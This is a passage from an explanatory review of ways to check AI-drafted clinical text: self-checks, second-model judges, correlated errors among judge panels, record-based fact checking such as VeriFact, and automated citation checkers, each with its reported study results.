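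These results suggest that the models could already correct many of the planted errors but needed a trigger to do so. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Most commercial systems also don't let users add words to the model's reply, so a clinician can usually send "Wait" only as a new message, where it may work more like "Are you sure?".

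The blind spot also explains only some of the mistakes models make on their own. When Tsui put errors that three small Qwen and Llama models had made into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 had little or no blind spot even for planted errors. Since the leading systems now reason before answering, 64.5% is probably too high an estimate of their blind spot.

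### Confidence and second attempts

A user can also ask how confident the model is in its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and had it answer the question a second time.

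The confidence ratings were informative but imprecise. When one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher rating about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answers did about as well, at 76%.

When Gemma judged its own answers, it approved 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so its catch rate was 32% and its false-flag rate was 2%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 245 were wrong. The check caught about 78 of the wrong answers, missed about 167, and flagged about 15 correct ones. This strong tendency to approve is a reason to write open verification questions, such as "What is the dose?", rather than yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the dose 5 mg?"

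The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%, whereas asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy in the vignette study. One likely reason for the difference is that Gemma rarely flagged correct answers. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but only about a third of the new answers were right.

The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, including plausible ones, than at rejecting its own. A model's own wrong answers are harder to reject because they are the ones it initially rated most likely.

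Kumaran and colleagues also looked for signs of error in Gemma's internal activity, recorded just after each answer and before the request to check it. This activity predicted which wrong answers Gemma would flag, scoring 0.958 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best combination of outward signals, such as stated confidence, scored 0.715. The activity also contributed to the check. When the researchers scrambled the answer, Gemma almost lost its ability to detect errors. Restoring the activity just after the answer brought back about 74% of that ability.

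The internal signal was much weaker at predicting which revisions would succeed, scoring 0.614, though stated confidence was close to guessing. A developer could use such signals to decide when a model should try again, but a doctor using a commercial scribe has no access to them.

### Training models to check themselves

A model that writes better drafts may not be better at checking them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems in two ways. Some training runs rewarded correct solutions. Others rewarded only correct verdicts on the model's own solutions, which a program had marked against an answer key. All the models then judged solutions from another system, with these accuracies:

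| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's checking and made the middle-sized model worse at it. It helped the largest model check almost as much as training to check did. The difference between the two kinds of training might therefore be small in the much larger models that clinicians and researchers use, but Chen and colleagues did not test those.

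Learning to check also helped the models solve problems. The smallest model averaged 21.7% on six maths tests after training to check, compared with 20.2% after training to solve. The largest model scored about the same either way, but its solutions were about a quarter as long after training to check.

The training also made self-checks more useful in majority voting over several solutions. Before the training, adding the smallest model's own verdicts to the vote barely changed accuracy on three tests and lowered it from 14.3% to 10.7% on a fourth. Afterwards, adding them improved accuracy on three of the four tests and made no difference on the other.

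This kind of training is easiest in mathematics, where a program can mark millions of answers, and harder for clinical notes, which rarely come with reliable reference answers.

### Slips, contradictions and missing facts

A self-check is most likely to catch an error when the evidence for it is in the text. If a discharge summary gives bisoprolol as 5 mg in the medication list and 2.5 mg in the follow-up plan, the model can find the contradiction without the chart. It can also detect a follow-up appointment dated before the discharge, or a percentage that doesn't match the patient numbers beside it. An LLM writes a draft one piece at a time, so it can't check an early sentence against later ones as it writes, but it has the whole text when it reviews the draft.

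A model reviewing its own output can't supply a fact that is missing from both its training and the material it receives. If a guideline changed after training ended, the model may compare the draft with the old version and "correct" a sentence that was right. Low confidence can be a useful warning in such cases, but only if someone looks up the claim.

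## Asking a second AI system to check the first

A different AI system may have information the first one lacks, such as a guideline that changed after the first system's training ended. It may also correctly read a medication chart that the first misread. The number of errors it finds depends heavily on what it receives with the draft.

### What the second system receives

The second system can receive the draft alone, with the request that produced it, or with the material the first system worked from. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three LLM judges received and measured their balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of incorrect claims a judge catches and the share of correct claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. On one collection of claims, the judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source document and 77.5% to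 79.5% with it. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a stronger judge did not make up for a missing source.

In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. An AI judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first passage gave a price range per square foot.

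Kumar and colleagues also found that giving the judge the source raised its catch rate by 32 percentage points. Giving it the requirements the answer had to meet reduced false flags the most. Giving it the user's question neither raised the catch rate nor reduced false flags.

The judge kept 98% of its catch rate when it saw only the most relevant 11% of the source. But relevance meant closeness to the claims in the output, so these extracts could leave out the evidence of an omission, such as the penicillin allergy in the invented discharge summary.

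Users can also give the second system the first one's reasoning, which helps some judges and misleads others. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had a small model answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. Their figures imply that one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, caught 42% of the wrong answers when it was given only the answers, and 26% when it was also given the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's catch rate rose from 71% to 92% with the reasoning, but its false-flag rate also rose, from 9% to 44%. When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

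### What it returns, and who settles a disagreement

A second system can return a pass-or-fail verdict, a score or a list of suspected errors. A list is the most useful to a doctor if each entry quotes both the draft and the passage it conflicts with, because she can then decide whether the error is real by reading two sentences. Asking for this evidence also slightly reduces false flags. They fell by about 14% in tests by Kumar and colleagues when the source sentences were numbered and the system had to cite one for each suspected error.

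Some automated workflows send the checker's list of problems back to the first system, which then rewrites the draft. This can make the draft worse if the checker lacks information about the task. Kumar and colleagues tested this on answers that had to follow specific instructions. The first drafts met 84% of the instructions, but revisions based on feedback from a checker that couldn't see the task met only 70%. Telling the system to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%. A checker that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements did almost as much damage as one that saw neither. A hospital would create the same problem by asking a checker to review a letter without giving it the hospital's rules for letters.

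When two systems disagree about a claim, a developer can add more models and take a vote, or have the models debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of such designs, found that majority voting was the most common way to reach a final answer (46.4%), compared with 13.4% for a separate judge and 5.2% for weighted votes. Debate can expose errors that a single model would repeat, but *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that it can also lead models to agree on a wrong answer. If the disputed claim is a dose, checking the chart is quicker and safer than taking another vote.

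### Training a checker for medical text

Most judges are general-purpose models that have had no special training in grading clinical errors. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, developed a training method called MedVAL and tested it on 840 AI outputs that 12 physicians had graded. The outputs came from six tasks:

- answering questions about medication;
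- condensing patients' messages into a single question;
- summarising radiology findings;
- rewriting radiologists' conclusions in plain language;
- translating parts of discharge summaries into Spanish;
- turning a consultation into an assessment and plan.

The physicians gave each output a risk level from 1 to 4. Level 1 needs no expert review, level 2 makes review optional, level 3 requires it, and level 4 requires an expert to rewrite the text. The physicians also labelled individual errors as hallucinations, omissions, or wording that overstated or understated something such as urgency. Fabricated claims made up 45.7% of the errors and missing claims 14.0%, whereas omissions were the most common error in the scribe audit by Draper and colleagues. One likely reason is that Aali and colleagues had told the model to add errors to most of the outputs. Their results may therefore be less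 informative about omissions than about invented content.

The training needs no physician labels. First, a model writes a normal output and a second version with errors of a chosen severity, from 0 (none) to 1 (dangerous). A grading model then estimates the severity of the errors in both versions. Aali and colleagues used GPT-4o for both jobs. A formula measures how well the grades match the intended severity:

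*Score = 1 − [c² + (d − t)² + (d − c − t)²] ÷ 6*

Here *c* is the grade for the normal version, *d* is the grade for the damaged version and *t* is the intended severity. If *t* is 2/3 and the grades are 0 and 2/3, the score is 1. If the grader underestimates the damage and gives 0 and 1/3, the score is 0.96. If it finds no fault in either version and gives both 0, the score is 0.85.

In the last stage, the researchers train the checker only on examples that score at least 0.9. Of the 2,000 examples, 1,131 met this threshold. The filter removes cases where the writing model failed to insert the requested error. It also removes errors that GPT-4o inserted and then couldn't detect, which may be the ones a checker most needs to learn to detect.

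The researchers then tested whether each checker could separate safe outputs (levels 1 and 2) from unsafe ones (levels 3 and 4). The rates below are for whole outputs, not single claims:

| Checker | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after | False-flag rate before | False-flag rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6% | 91.9% | 4.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 78.8% | 34.9% | 21.4% |
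| Qwen3 4B | 85.8% | 83.9% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 84.8% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 79.2% | 13.9% | 9.4% |

Aali and colleagues summarise the improvement with the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right. The average F1 rose from 66.2% to 82.8%, but most of that increase came from Llama 3.2 3B, which had flagged almost nothing before training. The average for the other four models rose from 78.9% to 83.3%. GPT-4o's score fell slightly, from 85.8% to 84.9%, because it missed more unsafe outputs, which outweighed its reduction in false flags. MedVAL therefore mainly helps small models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

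Training did help GPT-4o with the harder task of choosing among all four risk levels, raising its F1 score from 54.5% to 58.7%. In one case, an AI summary of a chest X-ray included the phrase "suggestive of pneumonia" although the radiologist had found no sign of it. The physician rated the summary high risk. Untrained GPT-4o missed the false finding and rated the summary low risk, but the trained version caught the error. On the 90 outputs that several physicians had graded, GPT-4o's performance was statistically within 5 points of a single physician's.

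Unsafe outputs were far more common in this test than they should be on a ward. If 50 of 1,000 real drafts were unsafe and the trained GPT-4o performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 40 of them, miss about 10 and flag about 89 safe drafts.

### Judges on other clinical documents

Results from other clinical tests range from excellent to poor. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of AI answers to patients' questions about surgery. Agreement remained high after a correction for chance (0.852, where 1 is perfect), which matters because a judge that approved everything could reach a high percentage if most answers were good. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a jury of LLMs can replicate expert fact-checking of clinical summaries. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a judge whose scores for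 summaries of patient records closely matched clinicians'.

A German-language audit was less encouraging. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that a hospital could run itself. In one task, the models looked for major or critical errors in letters to cancer patients. They found between 13% and 90% of the errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The model that found 90% also raised many false alarms. A reasoning version of it raised fewer, but found only 62% of the errors under the same instructions.

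The judges also favoured AI-written text more than experts did. When comparing pairs of discharge summaries, experts preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time, while one of the best-performing judges did so 66.3% of the time. This bias matters more when a judge gives an overall score, which could reflect a draft's style, than when it lists specific errors. Pakull and colleagues suggest using judges to select drafts for clinicians to review, and advise against relying on judges alone.

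These studies differ in language, models and tasks, so they don't show which factor explains the gap. Detailed instructions don't reliably help. In the German audit, rules explaining each criterion made every model's quality scores less accurate, but helped four of the six models catch more errors in the letters. A hospital would have to test its AI judge on its own documents.

### Whether a different model finds different errors

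A second-system check takes more effort to set up than a self-check, so to be worthwhile it should find errors that another self-check would miss. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. Claude itself and three models from OpenAI and Google reviewed the documents in a total of 900 sessions.

A self-check by Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. A review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two self-checks by Claude in separate sessions found 64 between them, or 42.7%. Using GPT-5.4 instead of Claude for the second review therefore found 21 more errors.

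GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. In the 29 documents with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors, while one review by each model found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation.

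The 56.7% is also the highest result from the repeated runs, in which the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and the pairs of self-checks found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song is the only author, and the records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions without the original output. A program decided which findings matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

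The 30 documents were Korean-language computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and none was clinical. The other companies' models did better than Claude on the tutorials, while Claude in a new session did best on the code. A discharge summary is more like a tutorial than code, but that similarity is a weak basis for predicting how well either kind of checker would do on clinical documents.

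The tendency to miss omissions more often than factual errors is more likely to hold in other settings. Depending on the model, reviewers caught 35% to 58% of the factual errors but only 14% to 21% of the missing features. Fox and colleagues also found omissions hard to detect in clinical notes.

Only about three in ten findings from Claude or GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real faults that nobody had planted. About 9% of the unmatched findings from the other companies' models seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. For the same reason, a second system could tell a researcher that a real paper is fabricated because it is newer than the system's training data.

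### Why agreement is weak evidence

If a second system agrees with a draft, the draft may be correct, or both systems may have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

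Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, also shared more errors. But more accurate models had more errors in common even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing two leading systems from competing companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

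Shared errors also bias a judge model's ratings of other models. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. Judges underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong. A weaker checker could therefore wrongly flag many correct statements in a stronger system's draft.

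Researchers who extract data from papers face this problem when they accept values because models agree on them. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four leading models extract 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 910 items. Of these answers, 14.2% didn't match the experts' exactly, and 4.7% were still wrong after the researchers allowed for differences in wording.

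Agreement was a much weaker sign of accuracy for difficult items, such as how a study had validated its model. The four AI models agreed on only 21 of these, and 8 of those answers matched the experts' exactly, compared with 506 of 524 unanimous answers on simple items. A researcher could reasonably accept unanimous answers about simple facts after checking a sample, but would still have to read the paper to judge its methods.

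In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each filled in 384 fields from eight orthopaedic studies. In 14 fields, one model was right and the other wrong, so comparing their answers would expose all 14 errors. Both were wrong in another 15 fields, and a comparison would expose those only where the wrong answers differed.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

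A statistical formula gives the number of independent judges equivalent to a panel of judges whose errors are correlated. Let each judge's error on an item be 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose every judge's errors have the same variance, σ², and every pair of judges has the same error correlation, *r*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items.

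The variance of the sum of *n* judges' errors has two parts. The judges' own variances contribute *n*σ², and the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contribute *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

*σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n*

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]*

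Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to ten judges that had to choose the better of two AI responses. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the effective number was 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation would help very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, about 4.8 here.

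The ten judges were five small open models, each given two sets of instructions. Hossain and colleagues also tested leading models from three different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and found that they shared even more of their errors, with a correlation of 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families.

| Panel | Number of judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
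|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two sets of instructions each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The effective number measures how much independent information a panel contains, and a panel with a higher number isn't necessarily more accurate. On the same 400 comparisons, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time and that of the ten small judges 60.3%, with ties counted as wrong. A hospital should prefer the three leading models, but it shouldn't treat their agreement as three separate confirmations.

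Kohli's task was closer to checking a claim against a record, because the judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item on average. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as its best single member (71.8%), and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the answers counted as errors are matters of judgement.

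A second AI system may make the same errors as the first, even if it is a different kind of system. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on material such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending only Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

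Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and improved the majority vote slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%. They recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a panel. A hospital could have clinicians find the errors in 100 AI-drafted notes, then count how many of those errors each system misses and how many both miss.

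## Checking against patient records, databases and papers

A source check compares each claim with evidence the AI did not write, such as a medication chart that a nurse filled in. Its main advantage is that this evidence is less likely than a second AI system to be wrong about the same claims. A chart can also contain errors, but they usually have other causes, such as a slip of the pen.

In most automated source checks, an LLM compares the claim with passages found by a search. Only the evidence is independent, and the LLM can misread either the claim or the passages.

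A source check also differs from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and then bases its answer on them. Retrieval can help a great deal. Heydari and Alavi describe a urology study in which a model with 8 billion parameters and retrieval outperformed one with 70 billion and no retrieval. But answers produced this way can still contain hallucinations, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* points out, so someone has to check the finished text.

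### From claim to verdict

The checker splits the text into claims, finds the relevant passage for each, decides whether the passage supports the claim, and reports the result. Errors can occur at every step.

LLMs differ in how finely they split text into facts. In tests on clinical notes reported in *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), some LLMs extracted up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. A draft with three errors could therefore have an error rate of 3 in 40 facts when one model splits it and about 3 in 100 when another does.

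Splitting can also create errors, as *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found. One AI summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The splitting model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, something a heart ultrasound can't show.

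A program usually searches for the relevant passage by meaning as well as by exact words, because a note may contain "COPD" where the draft uses "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". If the search misses the passage, a true claim will look unsupported.

VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built, then gives each claim one of three labels. A claim is "supported" if the record fully backs it, "not supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" if the record doesn't mention it. In the invented discharge summary, the 5 mg dose of bisoprolol is not supported and the chest examination is not addressed.

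Its report gives the share of claims with each label and a reason for every verdict.

### AI-written hospital text

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they took the account of the hospital stay from the physician's discharge summary and had an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, write another from the patient's notes. They split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into single claims. The final dataset, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070 statements. Three clinicians labelled each one after reading the patient's notes, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. If all three disagreed, other clinicians decided the label.

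VeriFact also splits the patient's notes into single facts and stores them in a searchable database. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of these facts, and an LLM reads them and chooses a label. In one example, an AI summary about a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts contained 30 statements, and VeriFact labelled 27 as supported. It rejected the statement that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes showed they had done so for a procedure. It also found no mention of the vomiting that the summary described.

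"No mention" means that the retrieved facts don't mention the claim, but they may not include everything relevant in the record. With the best search method, VeriFact agreed with the answer key on 70.9% of the single claims in AI-written text when it retrieved 5 facts per claim, and on 88.8% when it retrieved 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most the team's hardware allowed.

The results in the 2025 preprint differed greatly between AI-written and physician-written text:

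| Text | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Physician-written, single claims | 73.3% | about 65% |
| Physician-written, sentences | 66.6% | about 67% |

The final paper, published in *NEJM AI*, raised VeriFact's best result to 93.2%, compared with 88.5% for clinicians, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The comparison is uneven, though HLTH describes VeriFact as outperforming the clinicians. VeriFact was scored on how often it agreed with a majority label, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while the clinicians were scored on how often they agreed with each other. In the preprint, the best figures also came from different units, sentences for VeriFact and single claims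 for the clinicians. On single claims, the two were almost equal.

Agreement also isn't a catch rate. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so it reveals little about how many errors VeriFact caught.

The three clinicians disagreed most about statements that at least one of them had marked "not supported", which are the ones that matter most for catching errors. Agreement on these was only 31% to 34%, and close to zero after correcting for chance. Some of this disagreement is built into the calculation, which leaves out every statement that all three considered supported. But the result still suggests that all three rarely agreed a statement was unsupported, because a two-to-one split gives 33% agreement (one of the three possible pairs). If one doctor marks a sentence in a draft as unsupported, a colleague with the same notes may well disagree.

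VeriFact did worse on physician-written text partly because the physicians knew things that weren't in the notes available to it. It also tended to label claims "not supported" where clinicians labeled them "not addressed". When Chung and colleagues combined those two labels, its agreement with clinicians on single claims rose to 79.2%. They expect a similar problem when a doctor edits an AI draft. If she adds that the patient walked to the bathroom unaided that morning, and nobody had recorded it in the notes, VeriFact would probably flag the sentence even though it is true.

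Llama 3.1 70B also did the splitting and judging in the preprint, so VeriFact was partly a self-check, though it had access to the record. The final dataset includes verdicts from other judges, such as Gemma and Qwen models. But all the AI summaries came from one LLM and one drafting process, a limitation that CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* mentions.

### General medical statements

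The checker needs guidelines, drug references or published studies to verify a general claim, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, because a patient's record can't show this. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, three pharmacists and two LLMs checked GPT-4o's answer to a fictional 23-year-old woman. She was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a fetus, and thought she might be pregnant.

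The pharmacists identified 16 claims in the answer and searched Google and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for evidence on each. They rated 13 claims true and 3 mostly true. GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, each identified 13 claims and rated all of them true. According to the study, each model's agreement with the pharmacists was 86%.

This result can't show how many false claims the models would catch, because the answer contained none. The answer did understate the importance of folic acid and give conflicting advice about isotretinoin. In one place it told the woman to stop taking the drug after a positive pregnancy test, and in another to stop immediately, which was the safe advice. When a separate prompt asked GPT-4o to look for contradictions, it missed this one, although a self-check should be well suited to finding it.

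The models also judged 20 short statements about medicines, half of them false. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20, and OpenBioLLM-70B agreed on 19, rejecting a true statement about giving the antihistamine chlorphenamine to young children. Both models therefore caught all 10 false statements, but a checker that catches 75% of false statements on average would also catch all 10 about once in 18 attempts.

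The models had no documents to check against. They were asked to consider their sources but could answer from what they had learned in training, so their checks were closer to self-checks or second-system checks. This helps explain why GPT-4o took 42 seconds to check the acne answer, while the pharmacists took 18 minutes on average, including the time to find and record sources.

### Three questions about a reference

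To check a reference, a researcher has to find out whether the work exists, usually by searching a database; whether the citation details are right, usually by comparing them with the publisher's record; and whether the work supports the claim, which requires reading it.

The details in a reference matter because readers use them to find the text. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study covering 931 papers in which the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, was consistently the least accurate part of the reference.

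A wrong identifier can also lead to a real paper on another subject. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a model that compares claims with the articles they cite. When its developers asked GPT-5 medical questions, one claim about emollients (skin moisturisers) came with the PubMed number of an article about imaging in keyhole surgery. A program that tested only whether the number existed would have accepted the citation. The developers' model gave it a score of 0. It gave +2 to a claim about sleeping on one's side that cited a relevant article on sleep apnoea.

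### Automated reference checkers

Checking whether references exist is repetitive work that a program can do. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a checker from five components that they call agents:

- The extractor reads the PDF and separates each reference into title, authors, venue and identifier.
- The memory looks for a match among references that the system has already verified.
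- The web searcher runs a Google search and reads the top results.
- The judge compares the reference with what the search found.
- The scholar searches sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages if the web results don't settle the matter.

A reference passes only if every field matches. The formula gives each field a 1 for a match or a 0 for a mismatch and multiplies them:

*Result = title × authors × identifier × venue × year*

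If any field is wrong, the result is 0 and the checker labels the reference fake. The matching rules are strict about titles but allow for different ways of writing authors' names and for changes in venue and year when a preprint becomes a journal article.

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit and several other checkers on two sets of references. In the artificial set, they had made the 2,500 fakes by altering real references. The real-world set had 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts. The rates below follow from their counts:

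| Checker | Catch rate, artificial set | False-flag rate, artificial set | Catch rate, real-world set | False-flag rate, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

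GPTZero caught the same share of artificial and real fakes, which Shi and colleagues argue shows that the two are similar. But its false-flag rate rose from 17.4% on the artificial set to 47.0% on the real-world set, and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 47.7%. A checker that does well on tidy, artificial references may therefore still raise many false alarms on real ones. The general-purpose models also didn't reliably search when told to, though they date from 2025 and newer models may search more consistently.

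CiteAudit's flags also need checking. In the real-world set, about one in seven references was faulty, and three quarters of CiteAudit's flags were correct. If only 10 of 1,000 references were faulty, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 10 correct flags and 51 false ones.

CiteAudit labels a reference "fake" if a single field is wrong, so an invented paper and a real one with the wrong author get the same verdict. It does report which field failed, and an editor should read that before accusing anyone of fabrication. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark that has three verdicts instead of two and marks errors field by field. Its test material includes 1,000 biomedical references and 807 references from conference submissions that the organisers had rejected for fabricated references.

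CiteAudit doesn't test whether a paper supports the claim, so the misused trial in the invented paragraph on home blood-pressure monitoring would pass.

### Whether the work supports the claim

SourceCheckup, described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), was the best-known early test of this question. Its developers put 1,200 medical questions to five LLMs, split the answers into statements, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the cited sources supported each one. GPT-4 with retrieval did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers had at least one unsupported statement. The test was lenient in counting a statement as supported if any source in the same answer backed it, even if the citation beside it did not.

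A reader would be unlikely to question some of the unsupported statements. One answer stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the cited source found no support for that assumption. Another recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but the cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions.

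According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), the published version of the study covered seven models, and between 50% and 90% of their answers were not fully supported. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported. Work by van Dort and Heuss, summarised in the same paper, suggests one reason. The retrieval system they studied could cite a passage whether or not the statement had come from it.

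All these models are now old. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more recent test in *Human-AI Agreement in Citation Validation of an AI-Generated Subspecialty Anesthesiology Knowledge Base*. They sampled 570 citations that OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, had produced for a bilingual reference work on anaesthesia. One human validator and one AI system each rated every citation as a pass, conditional pass or fail, based on whether the article existed, whether it was relevant, and whether the summary and translation were accurate.

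The human validators failed 74 citations, or 13%. This isn't comparable with SourceCheckup's 30%, because the unit and the criteria were different. The more important result for source checking is that the AI's warnings matched the human verdicts poorly. The AI gave 274 citations a fail or a conditional pass, including 46 (62%) of the 74 that the humans had failed, but it also flagged 46% of the citations that the humans hadn't failed. Flagging the same number of citations at random would have caught about 48% of the human-failed ones.

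Li and colleagues treat the human verdicts as a reference point, not as the truth, so some of the AI's extra flags may have been right. But the AI was also inconsistent. When they repeated the search and assessment for 112 citations, the AI failed only 12 of the 17 it had failed the first time. It had originally judged that four of the cited papers didn't exist, and two of those verdicts changed. Since the AI can change its verdict on whether a paper exists, a researcher should look for a supposedly missing paper by hand before deleting the reference.

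*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a related problem in deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Working links and sources on the right topic hid factual failures. This matters because some doctors check an AI answer by looking at its list of sources. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said they judged whether the sources were reliable, and the references gave them a sense of security. Publication in a reputable journal is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the article supports the AI's sentence that cites it.

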